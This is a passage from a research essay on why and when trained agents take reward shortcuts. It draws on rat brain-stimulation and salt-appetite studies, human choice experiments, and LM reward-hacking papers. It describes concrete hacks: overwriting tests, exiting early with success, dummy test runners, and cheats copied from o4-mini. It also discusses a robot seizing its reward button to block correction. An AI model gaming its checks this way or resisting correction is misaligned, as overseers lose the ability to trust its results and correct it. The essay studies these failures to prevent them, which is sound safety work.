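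Cohen's agent in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* tests where its reward comes from to find out what it should pursue. Turner's robot, by contrast, already has a goal and treats the reward as a threat to it. An agent that is still uncertain about its goal therefore has much less to protect by avoiding the reward.

### A search strong enough to find the shortcut

Gao accepts that a trained policy need not have reward as its goal, but he doesn't think this rules out wireheading. When the agent, its sensors and its reward function are all part of the same world, some of the highest-scoring policies bypass the reward function, for example by writing a large number into the memory location that stores the reward. Gao expects a strong enough learning algorithm to find such policies. The resulting policy's goal might involve that memory location, or a button, even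 if the policy has no concept of reward.

On this view, whether an agent preserves its goals depends on whether it can stop its training algorithm from changing them. Gao thinks people often succeed because the brain's reward circuitry is comparatively simple. It can't detect that electrodes would be rewarding until someone implants them, and the rest of the brain can avoid such things before that happens.

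A commenter objected that even a strong algorithm can reinforce only what the agent has done. When a program reaches a fork and takes one branch, the update reflects only what happened on that branch. Bypassing the reward function would be reinforced once the agent did it, but the agent's current policy helps determine whether it ever does.

The reply was that a learning algorithm could use a powerful world model of its own to choose which policies to try, rather than starting from the current policy and adjusting it slightly. A milder version would be reward circuitry that planned a little and steered a person towards addictive things before the rest of the brain had learned they were addictive.

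The objection fits policy-gradient training best, because the robot learns from its own attempts, and if it refuses to press the button, it has no presses to learn from. The objection fits less well if engineers also train the robot on recordings of other robots, or on simulated presses, as Cohen suggested. The robot could then refuse every time and still learn to value the button.

Researchers may also push agents towards shortcuts unintentionally. One respondent to Turner pointed out that designers of learning algorithms want high reward and keep the algorithms that obtain it. The respondent guessed that Dreamer, an algorithm that trains a policy inside a learned world model, would produce something closer to a reward maximiser in a cheese-finding maze than the algorithms others had used there. Turner had considered this sort of pressure and thought it probably too weak to produce policies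 that care about reward.

Researchers' choice of training methods could select for or against agents that take shortcuts. If researchers noticed that a method produced robots that pressed the button all day, they would scrap it. But they would also prefer a method that finds rewards other methods miss, and nothing built into such a method distinguishes a clever solution from a shortcut.

### When goal preservation stops protecting the button

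The motive to refuse disappears if pressing the button causes no learning. This is an inference from Turner's argument, not a claim he makes. If engineers freeze the robot's weights and the robot knows it, then c is 0 and pressing the button can't reduce how much rubbish it collects later. Even a weak drive for reward would then make it press once the floor is clean. A robot could therefore refuse throughout training and start pressing once it is in use. Frozen weights may not remove the motive completely, since an agent that keeps notes or other memories could still pick up a lasting habit from one press.

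An agent can even have a reason to take the shortcut in order to preserve its goals. A commenter noticed that earlier theory about trained agents seemed to predict that an agent fond of raspberries would fetch the highly rewarded blueberry to keep its values. Byrnes thought the difference lay in how training works. He was predicting the behaviour of agents that learn continually, where a reward changes the desires of the agent that receives it. The opposite prediction fits training that resembles evolution and preserves whole policies that score well. If engineers copied the robots with the most reward each evening and scrapped the others, a robot that wanted rubbish in the bin would have a reason to press the button, so that robots with its values survived to bin rubbish later.

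Even a robot that never wants to press the reward button may remove it from the wall, because the person will keep pressing it and each of those rewards can also change the robot. If each of the person's presses had a 1% chance of shifting the robot's values in a way it would reject, the chance of at least one such shift over 99 presses would be about 63%.

In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says the AI would probably want control of the button for this reason, which he calls power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. It is still reward tampering, because the robot takes over the channel that delivers its reward. The robot might unscrew the button and never press it, but the person could then no longer use it to correct bad habits the robot had learned, such as dropping cans behind the bin.

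## What animals and people do with rewards they have not experienced

Both sides of the dispute about untried rewards cite the behavior of animals and people. Byrnes, for instance, says that knowing how cocaine works has not made him want it. Experiments can provide firmer evidence than such examples because the experimenter controls what an animal or person experiences before choosing.

### How the rats got their first shock

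The rat that led James Olds to discover rewarding brain stimulation did nothing to get its first shock. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), the rat was in an open area with wires running to an electrode in its brain, and a hand-held button delivered quarter-second bursts of current. Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last had a shock. Olds and Milner published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

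*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a box in which rats could send electric current to their own brains by stepping on a pedal. A rat looking out of the box's only opening would step on the pedal anyway. With the current off, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and then about five times an hour or less. A rat in this box would therefore get its first stimulation by accident.

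If the electrode was in one of the most effective places, that first shock made the rat start searching at once, although it didn't yet know what had caused the shock. It sniffed in every corner and handled whatever was in its path until it stepped on the pedal again. After the second or third press it stopped wandering and pressed once or twice a second. This fits Byrnes's expectation that a brain-like agent would need only a few presses to learn to want a button.

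Olds also had rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. These runs came before they had received any current that day, so by the later days they were running for a reward they expected. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats put up with more pain for the current than rats that had gone a day without eating did for food.

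Rats press a lever for brain stimulation until they collapse only when the electrode is in certain positions. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then continued at the same rate. Another rat, with an electrode further forward, pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session but only 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. In an early survey of 76 electrode positions, rats worked for the current at 36, avoided it at 11 and showed neither response at the other 29.

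None of these rats could have known what the current would feel like before receiving it. The experiments show how strongly an animal can pursue brain stimulation after experiencing it, but they can't show whether an animal that knew about the stimulation but had not tried it would seek it out.

### Wanting salt before it has tasted good

The best evidence that an animal can want something without first finding it rewarding comes from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). The researchers taught 12 rats that when a particular metal lever slid into the cage with a sound, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would follow. Rats won't usually drink anything that salty, so the researchers delivered it straight into their mouths through a tube. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing.

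The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again, at first without any salt or sugar.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, and pressed it over ten times more than on any previous day. Their interest in the other two levers didn't increase, so the injections had not simply made them more active. They didn't taste the salt again until later that day, and this time they mostly licked their lips and paws, as rats do when they like a taste. Once their sodium had returned to normal, they partly lost interest in the lever,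 again before tasting the strong solution.

An agent that knew only the past value of the lever would have avoided it, because every earlier experience of what followed had been bad. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, published in 2009. Slightly simplified, the value of a cue is

V = r + ln κ + γV(s′)

where r is the value that the cue acquired through training, κ represents the current state of the body and brain, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes next. In the rat's normal state κ is 1, so ln κ is 0 and the learned value stands. Suppose r is −1 and nothing of value follows. If a lack of sodium raises κ to 10, the value becomes −1 + 2.3 = 1.3, and the rat approaches the lever it used to avoid.

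If κ applied to every cue, the formula would raise all their values by the same amount. Since only the salt lever became more attractive, κ must depend on what the cue predicts. The rats presumably remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, and their brains gave that taste a new value because their bodies now needed sodium.

This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's model if the model is meant to cover all of an animal's desires. His agent can't check what its true reward function would return in a hypothetical situation, but the rats' brains did something close to that with a predicted taste. Wild animals often run short of sodium, so they could have evolved an innate rule for valuing salt, but they had no such reason to evolve one for valuing an electrode.

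Programmers can give an artificial agent a similar rule. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) describes a reinforcement learning agent with a "drive function", which measures how far the body is from its proper balance. The same amount of salt can then be worth more to an agent that lacks sodium than to one with plenty. Such an agent could value a familiar outcome differently in a new state if its designers had included the relevant need.

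### When rats have to taste the salt again

However, Robinson and Berridge cite other experiments in which rats that had just become short of sodium failed to choose actions that would get them salt. These rats seemed to rely on their memory of how good the salt had been, and changed their choices only after tasting it in their new state.

The difference may be that Robinson and Berridge's rats had a distinctive cue in front of them. Earlier experiments with cues gave similar results. Rats short of sodium drank sour or bitter liquids that they had previously tasted mixed with salt, even though the liquids no longer contained salt and the rats had not tasted any since the shortage began. Lack of sodium also made rats press a lever more if the lever itself was associated with salt. A rat can therefore know which action produces an outcome it needs and still not take it unless a suitable cue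 brings the outcome to mind.

It is also unclear which brain circuits do this. Robinson and Berridge found the greatest increase in activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, when rats that lacked sodium saw the salt lever. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in that region didn't change animals' appetite for salt. Whatever causes it, the behaviour is good evidence that a reward's value can change before an animal tastes it again.

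### Valuing a food from its ingredients

People can value things they have never tried by combining memories of things they have tried. Neuroscientists tested this with 13 unusual foods, such as tea jelly and an avocado and raspberry smoothie. Volunteers knew the ingredients separately but had never tasted them together. They chose between the new foods, then bid for them in an auction designed to reveal how much they valued each one.

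Brain scans suggested that they did it by drawing on memories of foods they knew. When neurons respond to the same thing twice in quick succession, the second response is usually weaker. If imagining tea jelly reactivates the memory of tea, the response to tea jelly should be weaker straight after someone has imagined tea. The researchers found this effect in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in part of the prefrontal cortex that also tracked the value of people's choices.

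The effect faded as the volunteers repeatedly imagined the foods, and it was weaker in a second group who had tasted each combination once before the scan. The researchers suggest that imagining a food can substitute for tasting it and train the brain's later valuations. If they are right, repeatedly thinking about an untried reward could give it a more settled value, much as imagined presses could train a policy.

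People can fairly easily estimate how much they would like tea jelly, because they already know how much they like tea and jelly. Someone who has never taken a particular drug may have no memories they can combine into a good estimate of its effect. They might draw on memories of alcohol or caffeine, but the estimate could be far too high or too low.

### Reading about a gamble and sampling it

People readily act on a monetary reward they have only read about, but their choices can depend heavily on whether they read about it or discovered it themselves. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students gambles for points that they could exchange for cash. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to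 sample its payoffs before choosing one to play for real.

In three of the six problems, the choices were as follows:

| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 points | 3 points for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32 points | 3 points for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 points | 25% chance of 3 points | 64% | 12% |

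The students who read about a rare prize were much more likely to try for it than those who learned about the buttons by sampling, who often didn't know the prize existed. The students who sampled drew a median of 15 times per problem, split between the two buttons. Someone who draws seven times from the button with a 10% chance of 32 points has a 48% chance of never seeing the prize. In the experiment, 18 of the 25 students never saw it.

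Recent draws also influenced choices more than early ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare prize is unlikely to have turned up recently, so it may have little influence even on someone who has seen it.

Researchers have argued about how much of this gap is psychological. Fox and Hadar suggested that people who sample simply see too few rare events. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that this sampling error is not the whole explanation. Sampling error alone still matters for a first trial, because a description can tell someone about a prize that they would probably never have found.

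These students already valued money, so they only had to learn from a description how to get it. The experiment shows that people can act on second-hand information about a reward, but not that such information can make them value a new kind of reward.

### When people are told the wrong thing

A description of an option can keep affecting a person's choices after they have tried it. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (Doll, Jacobs and colleagues, 2009), people chose between symbols that were correct with different probabilities, after researchers gave them false information about one symbol. People in such experiments tend to keep overvaluing what they were told to choose, even when their results contradict the advice.

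One explanation is that the advice changes how people learn from each result. Suppose a symbol pays 1 on 40% of trials and 0 on the rest. An unbiased learner's estimate settles around 0.4. If a false recommendation makes the learner give wins twice as much weight as losses, the average upward and downward changes balance when

2 × 0.4 × (1 − V) = 0.6 × V

which gives a V of about 0.57. The learner would then go on preferring this symbol to one that pays half the time, and more experience wouldn't correct the mistake. Another explanation is that people learn the true values but the instruction overrides them when they choose. In that case, they should choose better once they stop relying on the instruction.

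*The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that electrical stimulation intended to increase activity in the prefrontal cortex made people slower to abandon inaccurate instructions. This supports the idea that the prefrontal cortex helps maintain the bias toward instructions.

Information can change responses in brain areas associated with value before any new outcome arrives. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* (2016), people learned that one cue predicted something unpleasant and another didn't. When the researchers announced that the cues had swapped roles, responses in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex reversed immediately. Responses in the amygdala, which is involved in fear, did not change in this way. Some of a person's responses can therefore change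 when they hear a fact, while others need direct experience.

### Why drug use is hard to interpret

Drugs seem to be the closest human equivalent of the robot's button, since many people know that a drug produces intense pleasure but have never taken it. To test Byrnes's example on a whole population, researchers would need to measure separately how many people know what a drug does, how many of them try it, and how many of those become dependent.

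Suppose 1,000 people know about a drug, 100 try it and 20 become dependent. Dependence is ten times as common among those who tried the drug as among everyone who knew about it. But that difference is weak evidence about whether knowing about a drug makes people want it, because nobody can become dependent without taking it. The 900 who never tried it are more informative, if researchers can find out why they didn't.

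People who appear in a survey as never having used the drug may have had different reasons. Some may have felt no attraction to it, as Byrnes says of himself. Others may have wanted it but couldn't afford it, feared arrest, worried about what their families would think or knew that it could kill them. Still others may have refused it to protect what they already cared about, which is the motive Turner describes.

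The first use of a drug is just as ambiguous, because someone may take it to please friends, out of curiosity or to relieve pain, without particularly wanting the feeling it produces. They may also have come to want the drug by watching others. *On the origin of the reward function*, a 2025 analysis of how people acquire new goals, argues that people can start to value something after seeing another person pursue it, or after seeing it lead to something that person enjoys. It also considers whether verbal instruction can have the same effect.

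People who try a drug also differ from those who don't, so their rate of dependence can't be applied to everyone else. Asking people how strongly they crave a drug they have never taken would test Byrnes's claim more directly than counting who takes it. Researchers would still have to distinguish a craving for the drug's effect from a wish to escape distress or fit in.

Robinson and Berridge think their salt experiment applies to addiction. If a change in the brain can make rats want something that has always disgusted them, a similar change could make someone crave a drug far more than their past enjoyment of it would explain. They therefore reject the view, which they illustrate with a quotation from the addiction researcher Roy Wise, that craving comes only from past rewards. But their argument concerns people who have already taken the drug, so it doesn't show that someone could develop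 such a craving from a description.

The evidence is against any rule that a learner must experience a reward before wanting it. But in each case where rats or people acted without that experience, they already had some way to value what they predicted, such as a bodily need for salt, memories of familiar foods or a use for money. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker form of Byrnes's claim, that an accurate prediction may not be enough to make a learner want a reward. It wasn't enough for the rats that had to taste salt again. It is harder to test whether direct stimulation of the brain's reward system could be attractive in advance, because a rat can't be told what the electrode does, and a person who understands it may have many other reasons to refuse.

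## How a language model first takes a shortcut during training

A language model, unlike a rat, can learn about a reward from text long before it receives one. This happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of writing that includes articles about reward hacking and examples of code written to cheat.

Suppose the model has to write a program, and its reward depends on automatic tests. The tests are in a file that the model can edit, so it could either solve the problem or replace the tests with code that always reports a pass. Replacing the tests is strictly reward tampering, because it changes the scoring system, but most researchers who study it in language models call it reward hacking.

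### Sampling the first attempt

The model picks each token at random, using probabilities it has learned. Any program it could write therefore has some probability, including one that overwrites the tests. Let p be the probability that a rollout, meaning one complete attempt at a task, takes the shortcut. If p stays the same and the rollouts are independent, the chance that at least one of N rollouts takes it is

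1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When p is one in a thousand, that chance is about 1.6% for 16 rollouts, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.9% for 10,000.

A language model's p can depend on what it has read, unlike the epsilon-greedy robot's rate of accidental presses. A model that has read about overwriting tests may produce the whole trick as a familiar pattern. Otherwise, it would have to find each piece separately by chance, like a robot rewiring a panel at random.

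### What one success does to the model

Many language models now learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares several rollouts on the same problem. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, for example, sampled 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems at every training step. GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, which is its reward r measured against the rest of its group:

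A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose one of the 16 rollouts overwrites the tests and gets a reward of 1, while the other 15 try to solve the problem, fail and get 0. The average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the advantages are

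shortcut: (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ 3.9

each failure: (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ −0.26

The update pushes towards the shortcut about fifteen times as hard as it pushes away from any one failure. It strengthens everything the model wrote in the successful rollout, including any reasoning that led to the shortcut.

In a group of 16 rollouts, a shortcut gets the highest possible advantage when the rollout that uses it is the only one to score 1. Without the shortcut, all 16 would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. If seven other rollouts solved the problem honestly, half the group would score 1 and the shortcut's advantage would fall to 1. A shortcut is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems that the model can't otherwise solve.

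Each success also makes the next one come sooner. Suppose every successful shortcut doubles the odds of another, and nothing else changes those odds. Starting from one in a thousand, the model needs ten successes before it takes the shortcut about half the time. On average it waits 1,000 rollouts for the first success, 500 for the second and 250 for the third, so all ten take about 2,000 rollouts, and half of those come before the first success. (In real training, rewards for honest solutions may push the odds down in the meantime.)

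### Documents that describe hacking without demonstrating it

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether text alone could change how often a model hacks. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they had one of the company's models write two large sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. In the pro-hacking set, Claude cares most about maximising its reward and hacks whenever it can, and Anthropic's training environments are full of exploitable flaws. In the anti-hacking set, Claude never hacks, the environments are secure, and doing what the user wants is the most efficient way to earn reward.

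Both sets contained discussion of hacking but no examples of a model doing it. The researchers then further trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning.

The first tests used tasks whose wording encouraged mild cheating. One task asked for a persuasive review of a phone that emphasised its strengths, and the model counted as hacking if it exaggerated the features or played down reported faults. In the largest model, the pro-hacking documents raised the rate of hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the anti-hacking documents lowered it to 3.5%. In a separate model, Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the pro-hacking documents and fell to 2.9% with the anti-hacking documents.

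Two smaller models didn't fit this pattern. The pro-hacking documents didn't increase hacking in one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The anti-hacking documents didn't reduce it in the other, which often gave answers unrelated to the task. The scoring was also loose, since an innocent answer could meet a criterion such as overly complex language.

The documents also changed the models' private reasoning. In the largest model, the share of responses that reasoned about maximising reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the pro-hacking documents. It also rose, to 2.2%, after the anti-hacking documents, probably because some of them argued that obedience was the best way to maximise reward. Text written to discourage hacking can therefore make a model think about reward more often, which increases the number of such thoughts that credit assignment can strengthen.

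To test a more blatant shortcut, the researchers gave Haiku simple Python problems together with the code that would grade its answers. Comments in that code pointed out that a submission could overwrite the test function. The researchers had first given each version of the model some reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. The table shows how often each version tried to overwrite the tests, and what that rate would imply for 1,000 independent rollouts.

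| Documents | Attempts to overwrite the tests | Chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 18% |
| Pro-hacking | 0.09% | 59% |
| Anti-hacking | 0.01% | 10% |

The documents changed how likely the model was to use the loophole. They can't have worked by revealing it, because all three versions of the model could read about it in the comments.

An attempt is rewarded only if it works, and only the model trained on pro-hacking documents succeeded in overwriting the tests, in 0.03% of cases. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 rollouts is about 26%. A real training run may be much longer. Wu and Tang's runs each lasted 200 steps and sampled 51,200 rollouts. Over that many rollouts, even an attempt rate of 0.01% gives a 99.4% chance of at least one attempt, so lowering the rate this far would probably delay the first attempt without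 preventing it.

The effect was much weaker after the researchers gave the Haiku models more ordinary training, either supervised training on examples of good answers or reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless ones. Attempts to overwrite the tests fell to zero, or so close to it that the difference could be chance. Models trained on the pro-hacking documents still hacked slightly more on the other tasks, though some of those differences could also be chance.

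A measured rate of zero doesn't guarantee that p is zero, and a further experiment suggests that the documents can influence a model without the effect showing up in measurements. The researchers placed models that showed very little reward-seeking after supervised training in a toy reinforcement learning environment, where the grader accepted both hacks and honest solutions. All the models began to hack more, and those trained on the pro-hacking documents also reasoned about reward substantially more often than the rest.

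Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary. The two sets contained roughly 90 million and 150 million tokens, placed together at the end of pretraining, so the models were trained on these ideas in a far more concentrated form than usual.

### Documents that describe particular loopholes

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute implanted more specific knowledge in models while reproducing later work by Anthropic. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models on difficult programming problems with three loopholes in the scoring. A program could quit with a success signal before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or alter the test report to show a pass.

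In one setting, the prompt described these tricks in plain English and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them in most runs. For one model, the researchers also compared prompts that encouraged hacking, forbade it or did not mention it. The model learned to hack under every prompt, but soonest when the prompt encouraged it.

In the other setting, the prompt didn't mention the tricks, but the models had trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them. When the researchers asked general questions about reward hacking, these models mentioned those tricks 25 to 30% of the time, compared with 0 to 7% for models that had not seen the documents. But before reinforcement learning, and without a description in the prompt, they hacked at a very small rate, and the original models never hacked.

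That very small rate was enough for two fully open models, Olmo 7B and Olmo 32B, to learn to hack during reinforcement learning in each of two runs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20b and 120b were given the same documents but did not learn to hack. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, all four models learned to hack.

Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration to get hacking from the documents alone. They sampled more rollouts per problem than in the prompted setting and let each update raise the probability of unlikely tokens further. They also skipped groups in which every rollout got the same reward, because these provide no learning signal. These choices fit the sampling account, in which a model with a very small p needs many attempts and a large update from any that succeed.

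### Finding loopholes without implanted documents

Models can also find a loophole without reading about it first. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of programming environments with flawed scoring. The models got no documents about the flaws, but both found their first hacks fairly easily. The researchers had ordered the environments to encourage exploration.

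Some of the hacks surprised the researchers. They had built one environment so that, as far as they knew, no single trick would work on every problem. The problems had only one feature in common, which was that each test was a command that had to finish without reporting an error. Both models eventually found a universal trick by replacing the programs that run such commands with dummies that always report success. Other rollouts read the expected answers from a file and printed them, or did a long calculation before the timer started.

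In most of its hacking rollouts, GPT-OSS 120b first reasoned about how to solve the problem, then wrote something like "but we can cheat", and then considered ways to do it. These first attempts were at least partly planned, even though random sampling determined when the idea came up. Kimi also hacked, most often by writing the expected outputs into its program, but the researchers never saw it write that it was going to cheat.

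Kimi was also less likely to hack at the start, and in an environment called SWE-Fixer it never found the hack, which was to change the settings to skip every test. The researchers had more trouble training Kimi overall, so its low starting rate may not be the only reason it missed the hack. They also heard that Anthropic found it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks without documents or prompts.

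EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that when nobody asked the models to look for hacks, GPT-OSS exploited loopholes in about 25% of cases and Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, in under 5%. Qwen had also been slow to learn hacking in reinforcement learning, and EleutherAI suspects the two findings are connected. Training the models on examples of exploits mostly made them more reliable at finding exploits they could already find when asked, though a few exploits appeared only after this training.

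Oddly, GPT-OSS 120b learned to hack without any documents in one study but failed to learn with them in the other. The two sets of environments differed in many ways, including how many loopholes they contained and how the researchers ordered the problems, and neither study isolates the cause. The contrast does show that p depends on the task as well as the model. A document about one trick may matter less than an environment in which many tricks would work.

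A model that discovers a hack without implanted documents may still have learned about such hacks earlier. The developers of GPT-OSS and Kimi had trained them on a great deal of text about programming, and had then trained them further, before Yudelson and Ivanov did their own training. Either model may therefore have used hacks before the experiment.

The researchers also wanted to know whether a model that hacked against explicit orders would start to misbehave in other ways. Midway through training, they added a prompt telling the model never to hack under any circumstances. They expected it to eventually hack anyway, because training still rewarded hacking. Both hacking and reward dropped briefly, then recovered, and the model never mentioned the prompt in its reasoning. Tests for other kinds of misbehaviour showed almost no change.

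Models that had learned to hack rarely looked for the reward function in one unfamiliar environment, a maze. They could have found it by searching the computer's files and seen that it was easy to exploit. The few times a model did look, it exploited the function successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov think that training taught their models a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a strong general drive for reward. They add that a slight penalty on long answers may have discouraged searching.

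### Cheating copied from another model

A model may also pick up a shortcut from examples that nobody meant to include. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model gets two files, one for its answer and one containing the test, and must return edited versions of both. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, by rewriting the test so it always passes, or by changing the puzzle to one it can solve.

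The model could therefore see the test, and it was told in the prompt that it would get a reward only if the test passed. But only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then trained a model on answers from a stronger one, as many developers do before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining answers, or fewer than 200, were cheats, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The filter couldn't remove these answers because they passed the test by rewriting it.

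After this training, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, the cheating rate rose to between 80 and 90% in two models that had not learned to cheat before, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Llama 3.1 8B did not start cheating, though it had seen the same examples, and some smaller models cheated only a little. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with the cheats removed from the examples, cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

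The share of cheats ranged from 5% to 20% in sets of 2,000 training examples. The three small models tested started cheating later with 5% than with larger shares. Because every set was the same size, the difference can't have come from the amount of training.

The examples influenced which shortcut a model took as well as how often it cheated. After imitating o4-mini and then going through reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, as in the examples. Qwen2.5-3B, which had found cheating by itself, changed the target to match a sum it had already worked out and never edited the test. In one case, the target was 57 but the model could only make 175, so it changed the target to 175.

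Unlike the documents in the Anthropic and UK experiments, o4-mini's answers were complete examples of a model cheating. The student model had never earned a reward for cheating, but it had been trained to predict every token of a cheat. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test written descriptions, so their results don't show how many documents would have the same effect as 200 demonstrations.

### Why a higher starting rate need not mean earlier hacking

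Developers may not be able to predict when hacking will take over by measuring p before training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in *SimHack*, using 325 training runs on programming problems with two sizes of Qwen3. They recorded the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked. A model that hacked more before training could take substantially longer to reach that point than one that had hardly hacked at all.

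The formula for the probability of at least one attempt can't capture this, because it covers only the first attempt and holds p constant. Each training update changes p, and rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. In one environment, the model could see a few example tests and pass them without solving the problem. At first, most rollouts that did so were ordinary wrong answers that happened to pass. Programs that listed the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually dominated.

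Deng and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 64 and found that more rollouts could make hacking start earlier. They attributed this to a better chance of sampling a rare hack and reinforcing it. If each rollout has a 0.1% chance of containing a hack, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. A lone success also has an advantage of 7.9 in a group of 64, compared with 3.9 in a group of 16, although each rollout in the larger group counts for a smaller share of the update.

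The order of the problems also made a large difference. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few honest solutions can compete with any hacks the model has found. They built a small simulator of these dynamics and used it to choose four better orders. In real training runs, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with those orders than with four ordinary ones.

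### Failed hacks, retreat and return

Wu and Tang tested whether a model is more likely to hack its reward when it rarely earns it honestly. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard programming problems. The models could rewrite the function that tested their code, but no prompt suggested doing so. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

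In many rollouts, the models rewrote the tests from the first step, but most attempts failed because the models filled the new test function with real checks that their own programs couldn't pass. After about ten steps, they had mostly stopped rewriting tests and were trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message. These hacks worked and soon became dominant. Both models went through the same three phases in all five repetitions.

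The high initial rate of attempts didn't lead directly to hacking, because training discourages a failed attempt just as it discourages a wrong answer. Someone who saw only the first 20 steps might have concluded that the models had abandoned the shortcut.

On easier problems, Phi-4-mini earned enough reward from correct solutions to keep solving them and never went back to hacking. Llama solved fewer problems and did go back to hacking. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, with caps from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the cap was lower.

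Their remedy changes the rewards before GRPO compares the rollouts. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one in which someone games a measure and one in which the person does the job properly, and used the differences in the model's internal activity to find a direction that represents taking shortcuts. Each rollout gets a score z for how far its activity lies along that direction compared with the rest of its group. In the more successful version, a rollout with an above-average score has its reward r changed to

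r′ = r × (1 − α × S(z))

where α sets the strength of the penalty and S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is more than 0.5 whenever z is above 0.

Whether training discourages hacking depends on α. Suppose half the group hacks successfully, with a z of 1 and a reward of 3.5, and the other half writes programs that compile but fail, for a reward of 0.5. With α at 1, the reward for a hack falls to about 0.94, still more than a failure earns, so training favours hacking. With α at 2, the reward for a hack falls to about −1.6, so training discourages it. This may be why Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0% of the time after training with an α of 1, but only 24.9% with an α of 2.

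Without a remedy, Phi-4-mini ended up hacking in 99.9% of rollouts and Llama in 78.9%. With α at 2, Llama's rate fell to 15.1%. The penalty also applies to an honest solution if the model's activity resembles shortcut-taking, so it could hinder some legitimate learning. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the test problems honestly after training with the remedy, compared with 1.2% after training without it and 15.2% after training with no access to the tests.

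## Whether trained models use shortcuts they are told about or discover

Once training ends, a successful shortcut no longer changes the model's weights. The model can still learn about a shortcut from its prompt, a file it opens or a record of its earlier attempts, and it can use that information as long as the text stays in its context.

Suppose such a model is playing a word game on a computer that holds a file with the answer. To cheat, it must know the file exists and be able to open it. It may also consider whether the user would allow this, and even if it thinks the user would, it may prefer to work out the word itself. Awareness, ability, permission and inclination all affect how often a model cheats, so we can't tell from a low rate of cheating which of them is missing.

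### Telling a model where the answer is

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing awareness by itself. The researchers built Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a collection of text games in which the model can also browse simulated files. They planted answers and other shortcuts among the files, and their software records each use, so nobody has to judge whether the model cheated.

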